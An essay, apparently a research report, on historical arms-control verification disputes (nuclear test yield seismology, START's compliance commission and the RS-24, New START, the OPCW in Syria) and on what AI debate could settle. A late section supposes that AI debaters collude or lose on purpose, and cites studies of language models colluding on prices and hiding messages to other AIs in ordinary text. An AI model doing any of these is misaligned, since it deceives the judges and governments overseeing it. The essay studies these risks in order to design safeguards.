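President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in July 1974. Both countries said they had observed it since 1976, but it did not enter into force until 1990. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that the treaty's yield limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. The director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150.

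The treaty's protocol included a good way to check the formula. Each side would tell the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct test area, so that seismologists could compare them with their own readings. But this exchange would begin only after ratification. Some senators would not ratify the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements. The exchange finally took place in June 1988, though the protocol gave neither side a way to check the other's reported yields.

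### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends pressure waves, called P waves, through the earth. Seismologists measure their size at many distant stations and average the results into a magnitude. They then use a formula of this form:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

They find *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to explosions of known yield. The American values were secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published ones for the main test site of each country:

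| Test site | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 |
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 |

The first formula gives a 100-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk a magnitude of 5.95. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 320 kilotons. A legal 150-kiloton test would look like a test of about 470 kilotons, and any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

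The difference comes from the rock deep below the two sites. According to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, Nevada lies in a geologically active region where the deep rock is unusually hot and may be partly molten. This rock absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so it passes on a stronger signal.

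American scientists had reason to suspect this by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons. An earlier hint came in 1960, when Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada would. Albert Latter, who had co-written the first article on muffling nuclear tests, did not accept the statement because the Soviets gave no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues think the difference between the two sites makes the Soviet report understandable.

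### How much to correct

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

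Estimates that lean toward high yields make sense for flagging possible violations, because missing a violation may do more harm than investigating a false alarm. But the government was also using these estimates as evidence of guilt, which does not make sense because they will make some legal tests look illegal.

The correction made a large difference. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a Nevada formula of log₁₀(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2, which leads to these estimates:

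| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official American correction | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's preferred value | 175 kilotons |

Some Americans thought any correction was an excuse. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced one to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and pointed out that Soviet tests grew again within a year. This worry was reasonable, since the largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk did rise from about 5.8 to 6.2. If the early tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have exceeded it. But the Soviets may have started well below the limit, or moved their larger tests to Semipalatinsk from their Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

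To settle the size of the correction, seismologists used Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh found that, for 33 Soviet tests, uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as Rayleigh waves did. A correction of about 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk made the two sets of yields agree. Explosions can also release stress already in the rock and so distort the Rayleigh waves, but Evernden and Marsh found no sign that this had affected the largest tests. A separate estimate for Semipalatinsk, based on the travel times of P waves, was also 0.45.

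These methods did not prove that every test was legal. Even with the larger correction, Evernden and Marsh put the five largest tests at about 175 kilotons on average. They expected details of the rock or the formula to explain the excess, and argued that the Soviets would gain nothing technically by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, whose figures the Office of Technology Assessment printed, used a correction of 0.35 with adjustments for individual stations and estimated that the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk from 1976 to 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. Both groups thought the official correction was too small, but their averages differed by about 25 kilotons.

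### The dispute inside the American government

Roger Batzel, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Congress in 1985 that there was no evidence of Soviet cheating. His laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviets. Officials at the Pentagon and the arms control agency continued to support the charge of cheating.

Part of the case against the Soviets rested on a misunderstanding of measurement error. Seismologists said their estimates had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 the Pentagon's Robert Barker told senators that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or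 below. For three such tests in a row, the chance was about 1 in 64,000. Random error was just as likely to make an illegal test look larger as smaller, so the Soviets could not rely on it to hide a series of illegal tests.

A wrong correction is more dangerous than random error because it shifts every reading in the same direction. Averaging more readings or combining several methods reduces random error. With three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, the combined uncertainty falls to a factor of 1.5. But if all three use the same wrong assumption, they will give similar wrong answers. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore recommended measuring explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

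Its report also found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same method gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. Some estimates should exceed the limit if both countries test up to it, and the report concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, defended the charge a month later. He told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling Soviet violations likely. This reasoning treats a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation. Administration witnesses called the Office of Technology Assessment's report flawed but did not supply technical evidence when the committee asked for it.

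Most of this account of the politics comes from van der Vink and Paine, who favored a complete ban on tests. Van der Vink had also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their work is not independent of it. Livermore's conclusions and those of Evernden and Marsh better support the study's technical findings.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats agree on how to verify the treaty. They planned a Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would explode a nuclear device at its own test site, and both would measure the yield. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, each team brought its own equipment to both sites.

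The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion from close by. It works like this:

1. Engineers drill a hole about ten meters from the one that holds the nuclear device, and lower an electrical cable into it.
2. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, shortening it from the bottom up.
3. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens, and so how fast the shock wave expands.
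4. Analysts calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock.

The Reagan administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But CORRTEX also used a formula fitted to American tests, and an error of one meter in the cable's measured distance from the explosion could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For one American test of 62 kilotons, estimates ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons depending on which few milliseconds of the recordings were used, and analysts needed experience with similar rock to choose well. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could be as accurate after calibration at the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. The Soviets and many American specialists already considered seismology adequate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*.

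The Nevada test took place on August 17, 1988, with a planned yield of between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists, measuring from far away, got 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that an American instrument had registered an American "violation".

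The United States was probably right about its own test, since a reading of 163 kilotons is well within CORRTEX's stated uncertainty for a legal explosion. It had been much less willing to allow for error when it estimated the size of Soviet tests.

The second test, at Semipalatinsk in September, was needed to show how strongly Kazakhstan's rock transmitted waves, which the Nevada explosion could not do. The United States did not publish its yield, or the yields the Soviets had disclosed for five earlier tests, although van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviets had agreed to publication. In 1989, a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past tests. For four of them, readings from Norway of another kind of wave matched the stated yields to within 30%. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) later found that a revised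 formula for Semipalatinsk closely fitted yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. The Soviet and Russian governments supplied these yields, but it would have been hard to invent figures that fitted independent foreign recordings so well.

After the experiment, the Soviets accepted on-site measurements of their tests, and the two governments agreed on detailed verification rules. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped reporting "likely" violations and said instead that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The United States never announced that the original charge had been wrong.

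Politics also shaped this outcome. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. It needs a hole beside the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test, and talks about it could delay a complete test ban. But Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team at Nevada, says in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* that the experiment's main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists.

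### Agreeing on a test before a quarrel

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a measurement before either had a specific violation to prove or deny. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, which looked much like it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could tell them apart by detecting neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20's three warheads produced a different neutron pattern from the SS-25's single warhead.

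Before a dispute, neither side knows which result it will need, so both have a reason to choose a fair method. Once the United States had accused the Soviets of testing above 150 kilotons, every choice of instrument or correction favored one side. The neutron test was also easier, because it only had to distinguish two known missiles, while seismologists had to estimate yields close to a legal limit.

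### What AI debate could and could not have corrected

An AI debate in 1977 could probably have shown that the Nevada formula needed a correction. The Soviet debater could have cited the Alaskan test, whose yield the Americans themselves had announced, and the comparison with Rayleigh waves. The judge could have checked both with simple arithmetic.

The size of the correction would have been much harder to settle. However long the debaters argued about whether 0.2 or 0.45 was right for Semipalatinsk, they would have needed a reliable yield from that site, and nobody on the American side had one. The Soviets knew the yields of their own tests, but the judge would have had little reason to believe their figures.

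An error that both debaters and the judge share is worse, because nobody may notice it. Suppose all three had learned seismology from reports about Nevada. They could split the calculation into small steps and check each one correctly, yet still get a yield three times too high. Recursive debate helps the judge find a step the debaters disagree on, but it relies on the judge being right about that step.

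AI systems seem prone to such shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Two rival states could therefore train their debaters separately and the debaters could still make many of the same mistakes. The study used general test questions and models that are now old, so it does not show how often this would happen in a treaty dispute.

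Assigning the debaters opposite sides helps somewhat, because it gives the accused state's debater a reason to attack the formula even if it believes the formula is right. But the judge may reject a good objection that conflicts with what it already believes, as Claude Sonnet 4 often did in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Adding more AI judges would help only if they made different mistakes, just as combining seismic methods reduces only their independent errors.

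### A right to order measurements

The procedure should therefore let the judge order a new measurement and let either state request one. Leaving the decision to the two governments would not be enough, because one of them may benefit from the uncertainty. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists lacked data from Soviet territory.

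This right should apply from the day the treaty takes effect, even if some doubts about verification remain. Otherwise those doubts can block the measurements that would resolve them, as they did for 12 years under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. A new calibration can also help check old accusations, because once seismologists know how one part of a test site transmits waves, they can recalculate the yields of earlier explosions there.

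Each side should use its own instruments, and at least one instrument should rely on different assumptions from those behind the charge. Before the measurement, each state should tell the judge what result it expects and what result would change its position. In 1988 neither government had made such a commitment, so the United States could soften its charge without saying whether the experiment had refuted it.

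The accused state could still try to rig the calibration by choosing an unusual location or misreporting a yield, so the accuser should help choose the location and measure the yield independently. A large or geologically varied site may need several explosions, and the treaty should limit their number and cost. While the measurements are under way, the judge can return a provisional verdict of "not yet shown".

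Some disputes will have no suitable measuring instrument. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors can check nuclear treaties with physical measurements, while no comparable test can reveal an AI system's harmful behavior in advance. A treaty on military AI could instead limit things that inspectors can measure, as SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count them.

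## Settling what the treaty means: the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission

Many of the disputes over START were about what the treaty required, so better instruments would not have settled them. From 1994 to 2009 the United States and Russia discussed these disputes in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. It had no judge, and its members often agreed on a practical rule without deciding whose reading of the treaty was right. In 2007 they did this for the RS-24, a Russian missile that START would normally have prohibited. AI debate depends on opponents who want different answers, but in the RS-24 case both governments seem to have wanted the same one.

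### How the commission worked

Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, either side could call a session, which had to begin within 30 days of the date that side proposed. For an urgent concern about compliance, it could call a special session. The accused side then had seven days to reply, could delay the meeting by at most ten days, and could expect it to last no more than 30 days. The accuser could also propose a visit to the suspicious site, but the accused did not have to agree.

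After the Soviet Union collapsed, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to the treaty along with Russia. Every party had to consent to a new agreement, but a party that had not signed it and did not respond within 30 days normally counted as consenting.

The commission's talks were confidential, but its agreements were public unless it decided otherwise. By October 2009 it had reached its 56th numbered agreement, which appears in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). The parties also issued joint statements, "coordinated" statements in which each government declared matching positions, and unilateral statements of their own views.

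The commission could change its own rules without amending the treaty, as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". It could also agree on measures to make the treaty work better. The protocol did not explain how to tell a helpful clarification from a change that needed an amendment.

Much of the Commission's work was minor. The U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) and the statements published with it cover the safety of the inspectors' aircraft, a mock missile on display at a Washington museum since 1980, and the parties' confirmation that data tapes were free of charge. In 1996 the two sides disagreed about whether an old Minuteman I missile counted as a Minuteman III. The American delegation called the Russian position illogical but said the disagreement had "no practical consequences".

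When a disagreement did matter, the parties could agree on what to do and leave the legal question open. For example, they disagreed about when inspectors could measure the canister that holds a mobile missile. In 2002 the United States agreed to measure an SS-25 canister on its launcher once a year, "without prejudice to the U.S. legal position", according to a statement published by the U.S. Department of Defense.

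### What inspectors could see

Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries. START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors could look at selected missiles to check that none carried more. The treaty provided for 12 kinds of inspections and exhibitions, permanent monitoring at certain factories, and updated data every six months. The two sides also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. The United States hosted 30 inspections in 2002 and 30 in 2003.

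These rights gave the parties more to argue about, such as how closely inspectors could look at a missile and what its owner could cover. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) traced some of the unresolved issues to different interpretations of the inspection rules.

| Raised by | Complaint | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
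| US | Covers hid the number of warheads on some Russian missiles | New procedure for the SS-25 in 2007 |
| US | Russia moved new mobile launchers to an undeclared site | Resolved by 2010, according to the US |
| US | Russia kept some SS-25 launchers outside their declared areas | Temporary inspection rules in 2000, after which Russia moved the launchers |
| US | Russia did not let inspectors measure some canisters | Compromise on road-mobile missiles, not yet applied to the SS-27 in 2005 |
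| US | Russia did not supply all the required telemetry | Still open in 2005 |
| Russia | Inspectors could not confirm the number of warheads on the Minuteman III | US offered better views and said this should resolve the concern |
| Russia | Inspectors could not confirm the number of warheads on the Trident II | US promised in 2005 to carry no more than eight |
| Russia | US destroyed Peacekeeper missiles improperly | Both sides restated their positions in 2000 |
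| Russia | US turned five missile silos into launchers for missile defense | Unresolved in 2009, though the next treaty banned more conversions |
| Russia | US could return converted B-1 bombers to nuclear missions | Unresolved in 2009 |

### Counting warheads under a cover

START let a country cover the warheads on its missiles to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The United States said that some Russian covers were too large. Russia also placed other objects beside the warheads and declared that these were not warheads. In 1995 it confirmed that it had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction. Ten years later the U.S. State Department said that Russia still sometimes failed to do so.

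Radiation detectors helped, because an object that gave off no suspicious radiation was probably not a nuclear warhead. But START counted nuclear and non-nuclear warheads alike, so the object could still be a warhead that counted under the treaty.

In February 2006 Russia demonstrated its cover for the SS-25, which carried one warhead, and both sides recorded the dimensions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXX* (2007) describes the procedure they then agreed on:

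1. Inspectors seal a cable threaded through the cover's rear ring, so that nobody can take the ring apart unnoticed.
2. They measure four dimensions of the cover twice. The averages must be within 5% of those from the demonstration.
3. Russian staff put the cover on the missile with a sealed cord hanging out, which shows the inspectors that it contains the same ring.
4. Inspectors view the covered warhead for 15 minutes, then check that the seals are intact.

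If everything matched, the inspectors wrote that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads. The procedure worked like an information barrier made of rope and wire, giving a yes-or-no answer without revealing the warhead's shape. The first inspection was a trial, and the new rules would take full effect only if it left the United States with no unresolved questions about the count.

A judge could have ruled on whether the old covers "hampered" the inspectors, but the ruling would not have produced a better cover. AI debaters might have helped more by looking for ways to cheat under the new procedure before the two governments adopted it.

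Russia had similar complaints about American missiles. By 1997 the United States was letting inspectors look at the lower part of the Minuteman III's nose and was loosening its soft covers to show that there was no empty space beneath them, though it maintained that its earlier practice had also been legal. The Trident II was harder to settle. Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged* cites Russian press accounts from the late 1990s in which Moscow complained about the number of warheads assigned to the missile and about incomplete inspections. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2005), the United States promised not to put more than eight warheads on a Trident II while START lasted. In 2010 Russia also complained that the United States had withheld telemetry from some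 Trident II launches on the grounds that the missiles were British, as The Hindu reported.

### Launchers in the wrong place

A new mobile launcher counted under START once it left the factory, and its owner had five days to report it. The United States said that Russia drove some new launchers to a "break-in" area more than 60 miles away without declaring that they had left. In 2005 the United States found that Russia "continues to violate" these rules. The launchers were a small part of the whole force, but the rule mattered because a mobile launcher is hard to find once it is on the road.

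Another dispute had an innocent explanation. Russia kept 18 SS-25 launchers in maintenance buildings at two bases because it lacked the money to finish their permanent shelters. In August 2000 the United States accepted temporary inspection arrangements, said that they set no precedent, and planned a review after about two years. It later called the practice a past violation and closed the case once Russia had moved the launchers. The arrangements gave Russia time to comply without requiring the United States to accept that the practice was legal.

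American officials later gave a milder account. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reports the State Department's finding that Russia had observed the treaty's main limits for all 15 years. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the next treaty, New START, said that the two sides had resolved the most serious disputes, including those over SS-27 launchers and warhead inspections, and that the rest were minor and "went away when START went out of force". She also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating*. That claim contradicts the 2005 finding on mobile launchers.

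Gottemoeller wanted the Senate to approve New START, so she had a reason to play down the disputes. But Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, also calls strategic nuclear arms the one area where Russia had consistently complied since the Cold War. Ford was an official in the Trump administration and accused Russia of cheating on several other treaties, so his agreement is more persuasive. The public cannot judge the disputes that remained in 2009, because the two governments agreed to keep them confidential.

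Some of the Russian complaints influenced the next treaty. American officials said New START's ban on further conversions of missile silos for missile defense was largely meant to address Russian concerns. Negotiators could change a rule that the commission could only argue about, as with the undefined "heavy" missile of SALT I.

### The RS-24

In the early 2000s Russia was retiring its old multiple-warhead missiles faster than it could replace them. The only land-based long-range missile it was building, the SS-27 (Topol-M), carried one warhead. Adding warheads to the SS-27 would have slowed the decline in its warheads, but START prohibited any increase in the number assigned to an existing type of missile, so Russia needed a new type.

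On May 29, 2007, Russia tested the RS-24, which was essentially an SS-27 with several warheads. *Second test launch of RS-24 ICBM* (2007) reports that Russia tested it again that December, and that the commander of the missile forces then expected about five more tests over three years before deployment.

START's definition of a "new type" was meant to prevent a country from simply renaming an old missile. Podvig compared the missiles in *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007), using data that Russia had declared under the treaty. The SS-27 had the same number of stages as the older SS-25. The other differences were small:

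| Feature | Change that made a missile a new type | SS-27 compared with the SS-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weight | 10% | 4.7% heavier |
| Length without the nose section | 10% | 3.2% shorter |
| Length of the first stage | 10% | 6.8% shorter |
| Diameter of the first stage | 5% | 3.3% wider |
| Throw-weight, if the first stage's length also changed by 5% | 21% increase | About 20% greater |

The SS-27 fell just short of being a new type, so it counted as a variant of the SS-25 under the treaty. Podvig thinks the definition was designed to allow this. This classification had been convenient for Russia, but it now meant that Russia could not simply add warheads to the SS-27.

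The RS-24's legality depended on which missile it had to differ from. Its first stage was already different enough from the SS-25's, so compared with that missile, a throw-weight of more than 1,210 kilograms would make it a new type. That threshold was less than 1% above the SS-27's throw-weight. Compared with the SS-27, the RS-24 could not be a new type at any throw-weight, because the two missiles had the same first stage.

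The definition referred to "each type declared previously". Since the SS-27 was formally only a variant, a literal reading favored comparing the RS-24 with the SS-25. But this reading would have let Russia put more warheads on a missile it already had, which the rule was meant to prevent.

Russia could also postpone the question by calling the RS-24 a prototype. It would then not have to declare a throw-weight or a number of warheads until it had tested the missile 20 times or deployed it. START was due to expire in December 2009, before either was likely to happen.

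### The red section

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007) contains coordinated statements about the RS-24 that the United States and Russia issued on December 5, 2007. One concerned a single test launcher that Russia had converted from the SS-27 by replacing cables and boxes of equipment. Russia would mark the launcher with paint "or in a similar manner" and give the United States a photograph.

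The other statement concerned the factory at Votkinsk, where American inspectors monitored the gate. They would recognize an RS-24 by a removable red section on the front of its canister and a four-digit number painted on the side. The United States declared that its existing procedures there were sufficient.

Podvig and Woolf point out that a new type would normally have needed differences related to how the missile worked. A removable section and paint were a poor substitute. But the United States accepted only the name "RS-24 ICBM prototype" and ways to recognize one, without declaring that the missile met the definition of a new type.

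### Compromise or joint breach

In its favor, the compromise kept the missile visible to inspectors for the two years START had left. A formal accusation might have soured relations without stopping the program, since Russia could wait for the treaty to end. Podvig and Woolf present the settlement as an example of how flexible a strict treaty can be when both governments want to avoid a dispute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Kyl* (2009) argues that Russia technically committed no violation as long as it did not deploy the missile before START expired.

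Senator Jon Kyl disagreed in October 2009, saying that Russia appeared to have cheated on the spirit of START, if not its letter. He said the breach was not trivial, because the RS-24 would let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise deploy. Podvig's 2007 analysis was also less forgiving than the Center's. In Podvig's view, if the SS-27 was the right comparison, the RS-24 probably already violated the treaty, because Russia had to report the new missile's size and weight immediately.

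The United States had its own reasons not to object to the RS-24. The Bush administration did not intend to extend START. Linton Brooks, who had served in that administration, said its defense secretary had stated publicly and privately that the United States did not care about the missile. Brooks added that the United States had plenty of time to challenge the Russians, and "we as a government chose not to".

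That is good evidence that the United States, at least, chose not to pursue the issue. The legal result is less clear, because the literal reading of "new type" gave Russia a respectable defense. The two governments could have said openly which missile they were using for comparison and why. Instead, their statements about paint let each explain the issue as it liked, and let Kyl use it against New START two years later. Congress also received no compliance report between August 2005 and July 2010, although the law required one every year.

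### New START and the end of its commission

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* (2025). Its Bilateral Consultative Commission took over the role of START's commission.

Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), but Russia questioned how the United States had done so. The treaty let a country stop counting a launcher or bomber after making it unable to use nuclear weapons. The United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and some B-52 bombers, and Russia said it could not confirm that they could no longer use nuclear weapons. The United States insisted that its conversions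 met the treaty's requirements. Much as with the B-1 bombers under START, the two sides disagreed about how permanent a conversion had to be and how much proof the converting country had to provide.

The commission then stopped meeting. Both countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia resisted when the United States asked to resume them in 2022. Russia also agreed to a commission meeting that November and then backed out. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the United States first accused Russia of violating New START in January 2023, over both refusals. Russia cited COVID-19 rules, but the State Department thought the real reason was anger at Western measures against Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The department still judged that Russia had probably been below the warhead limit at the end of 2022.

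Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In response, the United States began withholding its own data in March and its notifications in June, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* mentions reports of talks about continuing to observe the limits, though neither president had approved this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimated that Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by adding warheads to existing missiles and bombers.

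An AI judge could have continued without a Russian delegation, for instance by reading written arguments and drawing conclusions from Russia's absence. But it would have had little to decide, because the right to inspections was fairly clear. The United States already believed that Russia was breaking the treaty, and it needed a way to get the inspectors back in.

### When both debaters want the same answer

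The RS-24 would have been a good subject for AI debate because two debaters could have agreed on almost every measurement and narrowed the dispute to which older missile to use for comparison. But a debate requires one side to make an accusation, and the United States chose not to make one.

If the case had come before a judge anyway, the American debater might have lost on purpose. Suppose each debater gains 1 point for its government by winning and loses 1 by losing, and each government values a finding that the missile is legal at 3 points. The American government gains 1 point if its debater wins, but 2 if its debater loses (3 for the finding, minus 1 for the loss). The Russian government gains 4 if its debater wins. Both governments therefore do better if the American debater presents a weak case.

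The theorems behind AI debate assume that each debater wants to expose the other's errors, so they do not cover debates in which the two sides do not want to. The judge of such a debate might hear a lively exchange over minor points but never the strongest argument against the missile.

AI systems can also collude without an order from a government. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI systems set prices for competing firms. The systems came to charge more than they would have under competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani and colleagues, found that GPT-4 was noticeably better than earlier models at hiding messages to other AI systems in ordinary text. GPT-4's ability was still limited, but today's systems are much more capable.

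Neither study tested debaters, and pricing is a repeated game in which each firm can punish the other for cheating. Debaters who met in many treaty cases would be in a similar position, since one could go easy on the other now and expect the same later. Holland and colleagues' work on hidden biases in honest answers suggests one way to signal such a deal. But rival governments would not need hidden signals, because their diplomats could agree on the deal beforehand.

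Using a new copy of each debater for every case, with no memory of earlier cases, would make spontaneous deals harder but would do nothing about instructions from governments. A better safeguard is a third debater that is rewarded for finding a strong argument both sides have left out. Another treaty member, or a legislature that had approved the treaty, could supply it. Podvig, an outsider, found the main problem with the RS-24 within about two months of its first test, mostly from published figures. A third debater could have done the same, but it would be much less useful when the evidence was secret. Governments that wanted a convenient reading might also refuse to allow a third debater.

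Two governments can prefer the same outcome without colluding. States make treaties for their own purposes, and under the ordinary rules of international law, a later agreement between them about what a treaty means is taken into account when others interpret it. The two governments should therefore be free to settle a case, but not to stage a debate and call the result an independent finding. The record could list a settled case as "closed by agreement", with the agreed reading attached, and use "no violation" only for cases the judge has decided.

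### Ruling on the words or sending them back

A judge that rules on unclear wording can end a deadlock. The United States and Russia argued for years about whether the rules for destroying mobile missiles covered the whole Peacekeeper or only its first stage. In December 2000 both signed an agreement on Ukrainian missiles, and each attached a statement repeating its position. A ruling would at least have settled how much of the missile had to be destroyed.

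An AI judge may give a treaty's words a meaning that neither side accepted during the negotiations. States would probably be slower to sign a treaty if the judge could later decide what its vague clauses required, especially clauses left vague because the negotiators could not agree. The judge may also favor the interpretation that appears most often in its training data, which could depend on how much each country's lawyers have published.

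Sending the wording back leaves the decision with the parties. This worked for the SS-25 cover, when both of them needed a solution, but it works badly when delay helps one side. Some complaints from START's first year were still open a decade later, and others lapsed when the treaty expired. The parties may also agree on an answer like the red section, which inspectors can use to recognize a missile but not to determine whether it is legal.

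The judge could instead decide the facts, list the readings the text can reasonably support, and state the result under each. For example, it could have ruled that the RS-24 was a new type if compared with the SS-25 and if its throw-weight exceeded 1,210 kilograms, but not if compared with the SS-27. The governments would then have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to choose a reading and publish it.

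If they did not choose, the judge's preferred reading would apply until they agreed on another. START similarly treated 30 days of silence as consent to a new agreement. The reading should apply only to future conduct, because a state that relied on a different but reasonable reading has not necessarily cheated. It should also cover weapons that a state is still testing. Otherwise a prototype rule like START's could postpone the answer until the treaty had expired.

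## Deciding who is right: the chemical weapons body and Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closest precedent for a judge in AI debate, because in Syria its investigators named the guilty party and its member states voted on the consequences. One of its main charges, that Syria had hidden part of its chemical weapons program, turned out to be right. But the Syrian government rejected the findings against it until its fall in December 2024. Syria's ally Russia shut down one team of investigators and tried to discredit the next.

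### Three bodies and two ways of counting

As Trapp describes it, the OPCW divides judging among three bodies. The Technical Secretariat finds the facts, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. The Executive Council considers what the facts mean and can ask a state to put things right by a deadline. If the state does not, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, can suspend some of its rights. The Council and the Conference can each take a grave case to the United Nations, where only the Security Council can authorize force.

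The treaty is vague about who decides whether a state has broken it. Some negotiators thought each government should judge for itself, and others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules and the Council's duties after a challenge inspection that the Council has this power.

The two political bodies count votes differently. The Council needs two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention works like a vote against. The Conference tries for consensus first. If that fails, it needs two thirds of the members who vote for or against, so an abstention has no effect.

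### From finding poison to naming a culprit

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. From 2014 an OPCW Fact-Finding Mission investigated reports of further attacks. It could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it.

In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to fill that gap with a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas.

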